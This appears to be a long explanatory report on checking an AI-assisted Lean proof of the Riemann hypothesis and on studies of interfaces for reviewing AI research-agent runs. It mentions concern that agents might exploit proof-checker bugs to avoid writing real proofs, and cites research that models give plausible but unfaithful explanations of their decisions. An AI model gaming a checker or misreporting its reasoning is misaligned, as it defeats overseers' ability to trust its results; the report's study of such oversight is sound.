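This "zeta function" always equals 1. It has no zeros, so any claim about all its zeros is true, and Lean accepts the proof. A reader could easily miss such a definition among 17 million lines. To rule this out, members of the Lean community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent programs then compared that statement with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code and found them identical. Sutherland also had Lean list the axioms behind the theorem, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had assumed the hard part.

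Finally, Buzzard asks whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean itself. Another proof had done so four months earlier, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, is false. The proof was wrong, but Lean's kernel and a separately written checker called nanoda both accepted it. The post's author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. If that is right, ordinary extra checkers give less protection than their number suggests.

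Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had spent the summer on a better safeguard. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. He has not yet seen an agent do this without being asked. His checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under Breitner's supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions, and it doesn't cover faults in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Con-ron, a second version written in another programming language, makes it unlikely that such a fault would go unnoticed.

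These checkers worked on an export of the proof, a 62-gigabyte file that contains the logical steps but no code that could run and interfere with the result. In Sutherland's tests, nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean gave no verdict, because they didn't support one type of definition in the proof. The checking is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. But a mistake in the Riemann proof would have to get past the official kernel, several independently written checkers and both verified ones, whereas in the Collatz case it had to get past only two programs.

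### The lines that people have to read

Every one of these checks takes a formal statement for granted, and only a person can decide whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Fortunately it is short. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines for all the theorems in the release, or twenty-four with the list of axioms. The one about the zeta function amounts to this:

```
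∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 →
  (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) →
  riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The second line excludes the negative even numbers because zeta is zero there too. Without it, *s* = −2 would be a counterexample.

When David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, he had left out the condition that *s* is not 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one of about −0.977. If Mathlib's construction had happened to assign 0, the original version would have been false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. Because the assigned value is not 0, the condition makes no difference, but an expert had still written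 one line of Lean without noticing that its truth depended on an arbitrary value.

Buzzard gives a similar example for Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is a whole number of at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a solution and the statement is false.

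Mistakes like these make a statement too strong, and they are usually discovered because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak, like the sorting specification that an empty list satisfied, is more dangerous. Buzzard relies on this difference when he discusses the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that an AI system from the company Axiom recently proved in Lean. Stating it takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked them all. He says the best evidence that they are right is that the system proved the theorem. The proof is reasonable evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, but much weaker against errors that would make it easier to prove.

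For the Riemann hypothesis itself, people could read everything they needed to. Mathlib doesn't contain the three statements about Dirichlet L-functions, so those come from Alpöge's release and need to be read more carefully. Two of them assume that the real part is strictly greater than 0. If they also allowed 0, both would be false, because some of these functions have zeros with real part 0.

Many other theorems are much harder to check in this way. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. OpenAI's October release included 290 results with Lean code, and Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

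### A condition that is always true

A critic named Nielsen read the proof from the final theorem downwards and found a condition, supposedly about geometry, that the code defines as `True`, so any object satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the code proves only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

Schiller (2026) tested this claim in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* by rebuilding the whole archive, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. Schiller then traced all 1,478,219 named items that the final theorem depends on. Nielsen was right that the empty condition is among them. However, the proof passes the condition from step to step, and Schiller found no step that extracts information from it.

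An empty condition does no harm to a proof if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Suppose a proof that 391 is not prime includes a certificate with two entries, "true" and "17 × 23 = 391". The second entry proves the claim, even though the first adds nothing. Schiller, who doesn't claim to understand the mathematics of the Riemann proof, similarly argues that if a sound checker accepts its whole chain of steps, it doesn't matter whether each intermediate statement means anything interesting.

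Nielsen's observation is still useful to people who want to understand the proof. They have to navigate the code largely by its names, and here a name suggests geometry that its definition doesn't contain.

### Maps and guides

On the day of the release, Bartosz Naskręcki's reading project was already recording which parts of the proof people had checked. Its map, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links their steps to 107 definitions and theorems in the code, a tiny sample of the million and a half items Schiller counted. The map shows that the difficulty is concentrated in one hard estimate about prime numbers. The rest of the argument derives the Riemann hypothesis from that estimate by methods that specialists know well.

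Others mapped the code automatically. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* draws every file as a rectangle, lets readers highlight the steps of Alpöge's timeline, and marks how good the evidence is for each step's placement. A classifier also assigns each file to an area of mathematics, but its labels match a language model's only about half the time. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared five Lean proofs and found that this one ranged most widely. Its steps are spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps connect two different fields. Zador is not a mathematician and generated the atlas with Claude's help. Maps like these help people decide where to look or whom to ask, but they don't explain any step.

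Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. It is a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, and is meant to read like classical number theory. The first version, with 164 pages, appeared on 21 November, and a second, with 265 pages, followed the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits a weighted sum over the primes and their powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code had already established the theorem, so these are gaps in the explanation, but readers of the guide still have to take the main inequality on trust.

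### Does a shorter proof help?

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein's group compiled the compact edition and ran it through six checkers in about five hours, and all six accepted it.

The compact edition is about 224 times shorter than the original:

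$$\frac{17{,}000{,}000}{76{,}000} \approx 224, \qquad \frac{17{,}000{,}000}{300{,}000} \approx 57$$

At ten seconds a line, a full-time reader would need more than 20 years for the original, about five months for the readable edition and about five weeks for the compact one.

The figure of 224 may exaggerate the improvement, because the original was probably longer than it needed to be, and cutting unnecessary material shortens a proof without necessarily adding insight. Alpöge had said in his note that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that he had padded the text on purpose. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he guessed that most of the material was unnecessary.

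The two editions also suggest that the shortest version is not the easiest to follow, since the readable one is about four times as long as the compact one. In Lean, a single word can stand for an automatic search through many steps, which saves space but hides the steps from the reader. Rubinstein's guide grew by 101 pages in a day because the second version explained more.

Zador argues that we feel we understand a theory when it is small enough to run in our heads. By that standard, how well we understand a proof depends on how much we have to keep in mind at once, so a long proof with a few clear ideas can be easier to understand than a short one without them. Sernau's rewriting probably helped here too, since it rearranged the argument as well as cutting it. The most complete written account so far follows his arrangement.

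### From prime numbers to zeros

People can explain the last part of the proof well. It starts from a sum over the prime numbers and their powers. Let Λ(*n*) be the natural logarithm of *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. Naskręcki's map uses the quantity

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

where γ is a constant, about 0.577. The sum is what the primes actually contribute, and the other two terms subtract a smooth prediction. For *y* = 10 the relevant numbers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. They contribute about 9.11, the prediction is about 7.25, and so *G*(10) is about 1.86.

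If the Riemann hypothesis is true, *G*(*y*) never grows much faster than the square root of *y*. The proof depends on the converse, which needs only an upper bound on *G*(*y*). A zero with real part 3/4, for example, would make *G*(*y*) swing up to roughly $y^{3/4}$ again and again. When *y* is $10^{12}$, that is around a billion, while the square root is a million. So if *G*(*y*) never rises far above the square root, there can't be such a zero. The same reasoning excludes every zero to the right of the centre line. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

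The actual proof uses variants of this sum, but the principle is the same. This part of the argument is standard analysis, and Lean has checked it separately, with the estimate about primes as an explicit assumption.

### The arithmetic estimate

Nearly all the difficulty is in proving that estimate. Alpöge traces the method to an argument by Stepanov about a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a repeated zero each time. So if every point in a set is a zero repeated ten times, the set has at most ten points. More repetitions at each point give a tighter limit on the size of the set. But it is hard to find a counterpart to repeated zeros for whole numbers.

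The new proof gets a substitute from theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, using a theta function related to the one in the quasi-Riemann proof. The proof applies about $\sqrt{x}$ lifts one after another, where *x* is the size of the numbers in the prime sum.

The clearest description of what the chain does comes from Baiying Liu's exposition, which runs to about 700 pages. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, takes a large family of functions and estimates the volume that they span, much as two arrows in a plane span a parallelogram. The chain of lifts gives an upper estimate for the logarithm of this volume, and the estimate gets smaller if the primes exceed their prediction. A lower estimate comes from arithmetic, and in essence it depends on the fact that a whole number other than 0 is at least 1 in size.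 Leaving aside a negligible difference in dimension, the two estimates fit together like this:

$$A - 3L - 2I \;\le\; A - mR + L$$

Here *A* is a large term that both estimates share, and *L* and *I* are limits on various errors. The number of lifts is *m*, and *R* measures how far the primes exceed their prediction, in suitable units. *A* cancels, which leaves

$$mR \le 4L + 2I$$

Each lift adds an *R* to the left-hand side, while the errors on the right stay comparatively small. Dividing by *m*, the number of lifts, bounds *R*, and because *m* is about $\sqrt{x}$, the bound is strong enough to prove the hypothesis. With only $x^{1/4}$ lifts and errors of the same size, the argument would rule out only zeros with real part above 3/4. According to Alpöge, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{x}$.

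A mathematician can follow this outline and see why the length matters. People find it hard to explain why the errors stay small through so many lifts. The answer involves Galois representations, bounds on objects called Selmer groups, and delicate comparisons of integrals. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of it. According to Liu's table of contents, the arithmetic fills about 600 pages, not counting appendices, while the final step from the estimate to the zeros takes only seven.

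Expositions differ mainly in how they treat this part. Rubinstein's guide relies on the thirteen unproved hypotheses for it, while Liu proves it in full, citing only the existing mathematical literature, not the Lean code. AI models helped with drafting, reasoning, checking references and auditing. Liu thanks a reader, Kaiwen Jin, for pointing out an error.

Liu's text is therefore the best candidate so far for a complete account that people can read. The Lean checks apply only to the formal proof, so they don't certify Liu's separate written argument. Torres gives the example of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, whose accompanying Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October. Number theorists have had Liu's 600 pages of arithmetic for only about a week, and will have to read them to find out how well they explain the proof.

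On 29 November, Liu and the company AxiomMath independently released papers that apply the proof's strategy to the zeta functions of two large classes of number fields. Two days later, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

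### Whether an unread proof is a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people have to be able to understand a proof and share it. For most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without understanding the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then use those ideas. Readers of an intelligible proof also don't have to take anybody's word that the theorem is true, since each of them could in principle check the proof alone. A machine can check a formal proof even if nobody understands it. On their view, such a proof may establish that a theorem is true and still fail to do what mathematicians need proofs for.

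One reply to the part of this argument about trust is that anyone with a large enough computer can download the exported proof, run con-leche in a few minutes and read the twenty-odd lines of statements. They would still be trusting software, but readers of long traditional proofs usually trust other people. A commenter on a blog post about the Riemann proof pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accepted long before it existed in Lean, even though, according to the commenter, nobody understands the full proof.

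The value of a correct but opaque proof depends partly on what people want from mathematics. Six weeks before the release, the mathematician Thomas Hales explained in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability as a support for science. The Lean proof is already very good for those purposes, but it is not much use to someone who wants new ideas.

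Few people who accept the result think checking it is enough. The Lean and Mathlib communities end their statement by looking forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas. According to Torres, Scott Aaronson also expected the proof to stand but thought it would take years to distil the ideas from the code. Alpöge calls the formal proof only a step.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether Alpöge should have waited. The mathematician Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a blog post by a number theorist, rejects this. In the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but now the two have come apart, and it would make no sense to throw a correct proof away. The post compares Alpöge to someone who has found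 a book containing the proof and taken it off a library shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. (After a reader objected that this made Alpöge sound too passive, the author agreed and admitted to not knowing how to judge the achievement.)

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also sets out to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Vakil released it a year earlier than planned, when Conrad had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, readers had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find, and he added a note saying so. Masullo presumably understands his argument, and specialists can read it, but nobody yet knows whether it is correct, whereas Alpöge's proof is known to be correct but is not yet understood.

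Later events give some support to releasing first. Rubinstein's guide, Sernau's rewriting and Liu's exposition all appeared within about ten days, and none could have been written if Alpöge had kept the files to himself. Conrad could fairly reply that Alpöge left the explaining to others. They did much of it with AI, so it is also unclear how much of the arithmetic any of them could now defend without AI.

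## Reviewing a finished research run: the Atlas study

People who want to understand the Riemann proof at least know that it is correct, but someone who comes back to a finished research run usually doesn't know whether the results are correct. No program can confirm that an agent tested the right hypotheses, used enough data or chose a sensible measure of success, so anyone who wants to rely on the results has to find out what the agent decided.

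In October, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published *Atlas*, a study of how people review finished research runs. They interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers, built a tool to help with these reviews, and compared it with an ordinary chat window.

### What researchers had trouble recovering

The 12 people worked in fields from neuroscience to economics and used AI agents daily or almost daily. Their typical runs lasted from five minutes to more than 19 hours. Everyone needed at least half an hour to make sense of the results, and three neuroscientists needed two hours or more. One researcher, whose runs finished within 30 minutes, spent longer making sense of the results than the run took.

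All 12 researchers struggled to work out what the agent had decided and why. A written plan didn't solve the problem, because the agent still had to choose which hypotheses to put first and what to do where the plan was unclear. One researcher saw an agent discard promising hypotheses for no visible reason. Another described "forks in the road" where the agent could have gone five ways and silently picked one, although the choice was a matter of taste.

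Other choices were buried in code. One researcher discovered by accident that an agent had fixed a sample size at 20 instead of 2,000. Suppose the experiment measured how often a model answers correctly, and the true rate is 50%. The standard error, which is roughly how far a measured rate tends to be from the true one, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2000}} \approx 0.011$$

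With 20 cases the result is typically off by about 11 percentage points, and with 2,000 by about one. A five-point gap between two models would be almost no evidence of a real difference with 20 cases, but would probably be real with 2,000. In another researcher's run, one wrong `if` statement invalidated an entire experiment. The researcher caught it only because the result looked suspicious to an expert in the field.

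The researchers also struggled to relate the outputs to one another and to their original goal, and several had built their own aids. One neuroscientist made a matrix by hand, with brain areas as rows, stages of the task as columns and the verdict on each hypothesis in the cells. The neuroscientist also kept the research goals in a file that the agent had to consult at every review. A research engineer built a graph that linked each task to the specification it came from.

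These difficulties affected how much work people gave to agents. All 12 delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question.

### How Atlas displays a run

Atlas runs a research agent and shows what the agent did. The agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works in cycles. In each cycle, it searches for new material, picks directions to focus on, draws conclusions from what it has, runs experiments, and notes what the next cycle should take up.

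The main display is a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and clicking it opens a card that describes what the agent did, how the step was meant to serve the goal, and what it produced. Branches lead to directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. Readers can look up the recorded reason for deferring or ruling out a direction.

Atlas can also arrange the outputs in six ways: as a list, a timeline, clusters by topic, a table, a plot with two axes, or a graph of their connections. A paper selected in one view stays selected in the next. From any output, the reader can follow a link to the turn that produced it, and from there go back up the tree to the goal. Provenance means recorded links like these, from an output back to the decisions, data and goals behind it.

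### Following a finding back to its metric

Suh and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented researcher, Paul, who studies retrieval-augmented generation. In this technique, a language model looks up passages of text before it answers a question. Paul wants to know when and why it fails on tasks that require reasoning across long texts. He leaves the agent to work for an hour and a half, and next morning he finds 156 outputs, including 120 papers, six experiments and ten findings. In simplified form, the top of his tree would look like this:

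```
Goal: when and why does retrieval-augmented generation fail?
├── pursued:   irrelevant passages among those retrieved
├── pursued:   position of the useful passage
├── pursued:   size of the chunks of text
└── ruled out: reasoning in several steps
               (question underspecified given the literature)
```

One finding, which the agent rated high-confidence, is that the position of a passage hurts performance more than irrelevant passages do. Paul follows the link to the hypothesis behind this finding. The hypothesis card shows that the agent based it on four papers and tested it by moving passages around in three benchmark tasks.

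He then opens the experiment and sees that the agent scored answers by exact match, which accepts only the expected wording. If the expected answer is "1912", a model that writes "in April 1912" gets no credit. The drop in performance might therefore reflect a change in how the model phrased its answers, not in how well it reasoned. Paul finds a second experiment that used a different metric and reported a smaller effect. He decides that the effect of position is worth investigating, but that its size is still uncertain.

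Paul found the right experiment quickly by following the links, but the tree contained no warning about the problem with the metric. He noticed the problem by inspecting the experiment's code and results, but he needed to know already that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions. A less experienced reader could follow the same links and miss it.

### The comparison with a chat window

For the experiment, 14 researchers who use AI agents each submitted two questions from their own work, and the team generated one run per question by the same procedure. Each participant reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a chat panel with a document viewer beside it, and the order varied between participants. They had 20 minutes per run for tasks such as finding a decision they would have made differently and choosing a next step. In both conditions they could ask the agent for summaries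 and explanations.

The 28 runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 outputs each, most of them papers the agent had retrieved. The average tree had 16 turns, 22 deferred directions and six ruled-out directions.

On a seven-point scale, the median rating for seeing what the agent had decided and why was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat. For making sense of the outputs, the medians were 6.0 and 4.0. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat. The improvement was smaller for connecting the work to the research goal, where five people rated both interfaces the same.

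The main result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the sample was small. All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding the agent's decisions. If they had chosen at random, the probability of this would have been $1/2^{14}$, or 1 in 16,384.

Some participants had reservations. A visualization researcher slightly favoured the chat in one question about overall preference and rated it a little higher for making sense of the outputs (4.5 against 4.0), but chose Atlas when asked to compare the two directly. Three people found it easier to keep their bearings in the chat because Atlas's extra structure gave them more places to get lost, though two of them thought they just needed more practice. For another participant, workload was slightly higher with Atlas (9.5 against 8.7). One person found the two interfaces equally useful for judging whether the findings addressed the research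 goal, since the final documents were just as easy to read in either.

### Information that is there but hard to find

The chat condition contained the same pursued, deferred and ruled-out directions as the tree, but they were written into the agent's running account of its work, and participants often couldn't find the paths the agent had abandoned. One participant, scrolling through the transcript, said that inspecting so much material felt like "productive procrastination".

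Asking the agent helps only if researchers know what to ask. They can ask why the agent dropped a hypothesis, but only after discovering that the hypothesis existed. The tree lets them come across dropped hypotheses without looking for them. Eight of the 14 participants used the abandoned directions as a list of ideas to try next.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to solve the difficulty by publishing complete logs. In a small experiment on how much the display of a log can matter, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026, *Graphectory Viewer*) gave five people sets of 25 execution logs from coding agents and ten minutes to find, for example, a run in which the agent had repeated a command at least 20 times. Participants gave 2 correct answers out of 25 with an ordinary text viewer and 21 with a viewer that draws each run as a graph. The tool comes with a collection of nearly 4,000 runs, in which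 the average log has more than 35,000 lines and the average graph has about 35 nodes, each linked to the original entries.

The gap is this large partly because everyone used the text viewer first and the tasks suited a graph. A short script could also have counted the repeated commands. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit in a better-balanced test, in which eight people answered questions about what had happened in two machine-learning runs. They were 38% faster with the new interface than with an existing dashboard, and 93% of their answers were correct, compared with 80% with the dashboard. Both experiments tested how well people could look things up, which is easier than judging whether the research was any good.

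### Whether reviewers catch more errors

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether Atlas helps people check a run more accurately or do better research afterwards. Participants rated statements such as "I could defend my understanding of this run", but were not then asked to defend it. The clearest example of a participant catching an error comes from a later trial, in which six of the participants used Atlas for about a week. One had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

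The runs also complicate the comparison. Those that people reviewed in Atlas were smaller on average, with 151 outputs against 190, which may have made the work feel lighter. The difference varied so much between participants, however, that it could easily be chance. In addition, 11 of the 14 Atlas runs contained no outputs of the type "finding", so most participants couldn't start from a finding as Paul did and had to work from hypotheses, experiments or written syntheses.

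Other researchers have tested whether people notice mistakes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, built Trace2Flow, which redraws a finished run as a flowchart. They asked 20 people whether an agent had completed an office task correctly. People who saw only the chat gave the right verdict in 7 of 23 sessions (30%), and those who also had the flowchart did so in 15 of 23 (65%). The benefit depended on the kind of mistake:

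| What went wrong | Right verdict, chat only | Right verdict, with flowchart |
|---|---|---|
| The request sent relevant and irrelevant articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a separate list for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

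The first two mistakes changed the shape of the flowchart, because a branch went to the wrong place or was missing. The fictional place was a wrong detail inside a step that otherwise looked normal. The sample size of 20 and the faulty `if` statement from the interviews are also details like this, so a tree probably wouldn't have helped much to expose them unless the agent had recorded them as decisions.

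Every run in this experiment contained a mistake, so a person who rejected all of them would have scored 100%. The flowchart may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling good runs from bad ones.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, avoided this problem by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. It tested an interface that listed the requirements of a task and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve people judged 77% of the answers correctly with the interface and 73% without it, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small group. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.6).

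In an earlier round, the same team tried a flowchart, and people using it recognized only 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of requirements and assumptions, people recognized 65%, but the tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Atlas could mislead people in the same way, since it presents a run as a series of sensible steps with a reason for each. Its users felt more confident, but we can't tell from the study whether that confidence was justified.

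### Who writes the reasons

A design rationale is the set of reasons for choosing one design over the alternatives. In Atlas, the agent writes this rationale as it works, following detailed instructions. When it selects a direction, it must explain why that direction serves the goal better than the runner-up. It must also list two or three deferred directions, with a reason for each, unless only one path was plausible.

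The research questions in the experiment came with further instructions. In the examples Suh and colleagues reproduce, the agent had to generate exactly four hypotheses per cycle, test the best two, and briefly note what it had excluded and why. One participant was pleased to find that the agent had proposed "four or five hypotheses" and tested only two. If that run had the same instructions, the agent was only following them. Some of the 22 deferred directions in an average tree may also exist only because the instructions required them. They can still be good ideas for the next experiment, but they are weak evidence of what the agent seriously considered.

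A stated reason may also differ from what determined the choice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models can give coherent but misleading explanations of their own decisions, and that these probably don't come from introspection. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a direct test in which experimenters made an agent accept, as the first step of its reasoning, a premise that denied human-caused climate change. The agent's final answer was almost identical to the one it had given before, with a similarity score of 0.97, so the written reasoning evidently hadn't determined the answer.

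However, a model choosing between two new hypotheses can't fall back on a known answer, as it can with a question about climate change, so its written reasoning might matter more. Suh and colleagues did not run a similar test on Atlas. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that a mismatch of this kind makes the displayed reasons unreliable for an audit, especially if people read them only after the agent has acted, though it does not prove that the model meant to deceive anyone.

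Readers can check some reasons against the agent's actions, though not one such as "less promising". If the reason on a card for dropping a direction is that no suitable dataset existed, the log should contain a search for one. Paul's agent ruled out multi-step reasoning as a direction because the question was underspecified given the available literature. He could check how hard the agent had looked for papers on it, since a poor search would have led to the same conclusion.

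Many developers already prefer evidence of this sort. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 people, who questioned the reliability of agents' summaries and wanted to see recorded actions and their results. The team's viewer, VibeTrace, is built around such records. In a test on ten excerpts from real coding sessions, 20 other people correctly answered 95% of questions about what had happened and what had gone wrong when they used VibeTrace, compared with 76% when they read the ordinary log.

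During the week-long trial of Atlas, two people could see certain branches but couldn't find the reasoning behind them. Suh and colleagues suggest recording the criteria behind each decision. This would give readers more to examine, but any criteria the agent writes will need the same checks as the other reasons it gives.

### AgentTrails and Graph of Trace

Two related tools depend less on the agent's explanations. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a run afterwards from its ordinary log. If one step creates a file called `clean.csv` and a later step opens it, AgentTrails links the two steps. It treats weaker clues, such as a value that appears in two places, as possible links, and a language model helps assess them. The resulting graph keeps possible links separate from exact matches, so readers can tell how good the evidence is.

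AgentTrails can also combine several runs of the same task. In one example from cancer research, this made it easy to see that the highest-scoring run had taken a direct route through the data while the others made detours. The evidence for AgentTrails so far comes from worked examples like this one, not from a user study. Links between files show what a result depends on, but not why the agent produced it. If the agent dropped a hypothesis without running anything, there may be no link.

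*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its graph while the agent is still working. The agent reports each finished subtask to a second AI agent, the monitor, which works out where it belongs in the graph. A program then adds it to a record whose entries cannot be changed later. Five experts tried this on seven research tasks and judged 101 of 103 steps and 120 of 125 links correct. They rated its usability at 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.51 for reading the raw dialogue, logs and code.

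After a long run, the monitor sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one in the graph, so independent experiments seemed to follow from each other. The graph also lacks any step the agent fails to report. The agent's instructions limit reports to actions it has carried out and exclude planning, debugging and exploratory work, so many of the abandoned ideas that Atlas users found helpful would never appear.

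*BrainPilot* (2026), a system for automated brain research, already includes Graph of Trace, and its users can inspect each step and correct the work while it continues. Like the tree in Atlas, its graph can contain only what the agents reported at the time. This is one reason other researchers are designing standard formats for agents' records.

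## Records the agent keeps while it works: agent-native research artifacts

A standard format would let later readers look for an agent's decisions in the same place in every project. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, April 2026) proposes one, the agent-native research artifact, to replace the research paper as the main product of research. The artifact is a folder of linked text files that an AI agent can search and use directly. An agent would use these files to produce a paper, slides or a conversation about the work when people asked for one.

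### What papers leave out

The proposal starts from two complaints. Papers present research as a straight line from question to result, so readers rarely learn about failed attempts. They also give enough detail to convince a reviewer, but often too little for anyone to repeat the work.

To measure the missing detail, the team used PaperBench, a benchmark for which experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers. A language model compared each requirement with the paper's text and judged that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. About a quarter of the gaps were missing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training starts. (Some of these details may be in the code that accompanies 15 of the papers, which this analysis didn't cover.)

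The team analysed 24,008 runs in which 21 AI models worked on 228 tasks. Failed runs, meaning those that didn't reach the task's reference score, accounted for 90.2% of the total cost of $63,483.

A record of failures would not necessarily have saved 90% of the money. Hard tasks take longer and agents fail at them more often, so failed runs would cost more even if no agent repeated another's mistake. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks, 73.4% of runs missed the reference score, compared with 0.7% on the most clearly defined tasks. Liu and colleagues also point out that a failed run can be useful because it rules something out, and they consider its cost a waste only when the next agent can't see the failure and repeats it. Their token figures are harder to trust, because they put the failed runs' share at 59.2% but their per-run averages imply about 80%.

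### Four linked folders

In simplified form, the proposed artifact looks like this:

```
PAPER.md     summary and index
logic/       claims, planned experiments, design choices
src/         code, settings, software versions
trace/       questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends,
             changes of direction
evidence/    exact results and training logs
```

An agent reads the short index first, then opens only the files it needs. The `trace` folder holds the history as a branching tree. An entry for a dead end gives the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson.

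Every claim has an identifier, a statement, a condition that would refute it, and the identifiers of the experiments that support it. The entry for an experiment describes the set-up and the expected direction of the result, for example that method A beats method B. The exact numbers are only in the `evidence` folder. A reader who doubts a claim can go from the claim to the experiment and then to the numbers, and entries for design choices also point to the code. Keeping the numbers separate also lets an agent repeat an experiment without the `evidence` folder, so it can't simply copy the numbers.

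*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) observes that even with its links, the format can store two experiments without stating how they relate. If one succeeded and the other failed, a reader still has to work out whether the failure casts doubt on the success.

### When the agent writes it

The Live Research Manager is a set of instructions that has an ordinary coding agent keep the research record. It doesn't interrupt the working session. When the session ends, the agent reviews the conversation, tool outputs and code changes, and files the decisions, experiments and dead ends it finds. It labels each entry as the researcher's idea, an AI suggestion, something the AI did, or an AI suggestion that the researcher revised. An AI suggestion keeps that label until the researcher confirms it.

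New observations stay in a separate folder until there is a sign that the matter is settled. The sign can be that the researcher explicitly agrees, comments on the result of an experiment, or moves on to another topic, or that later work comes to depend on the observation. If two entries contradict each other, the manager keeps both and leaves the decision to the researcher.

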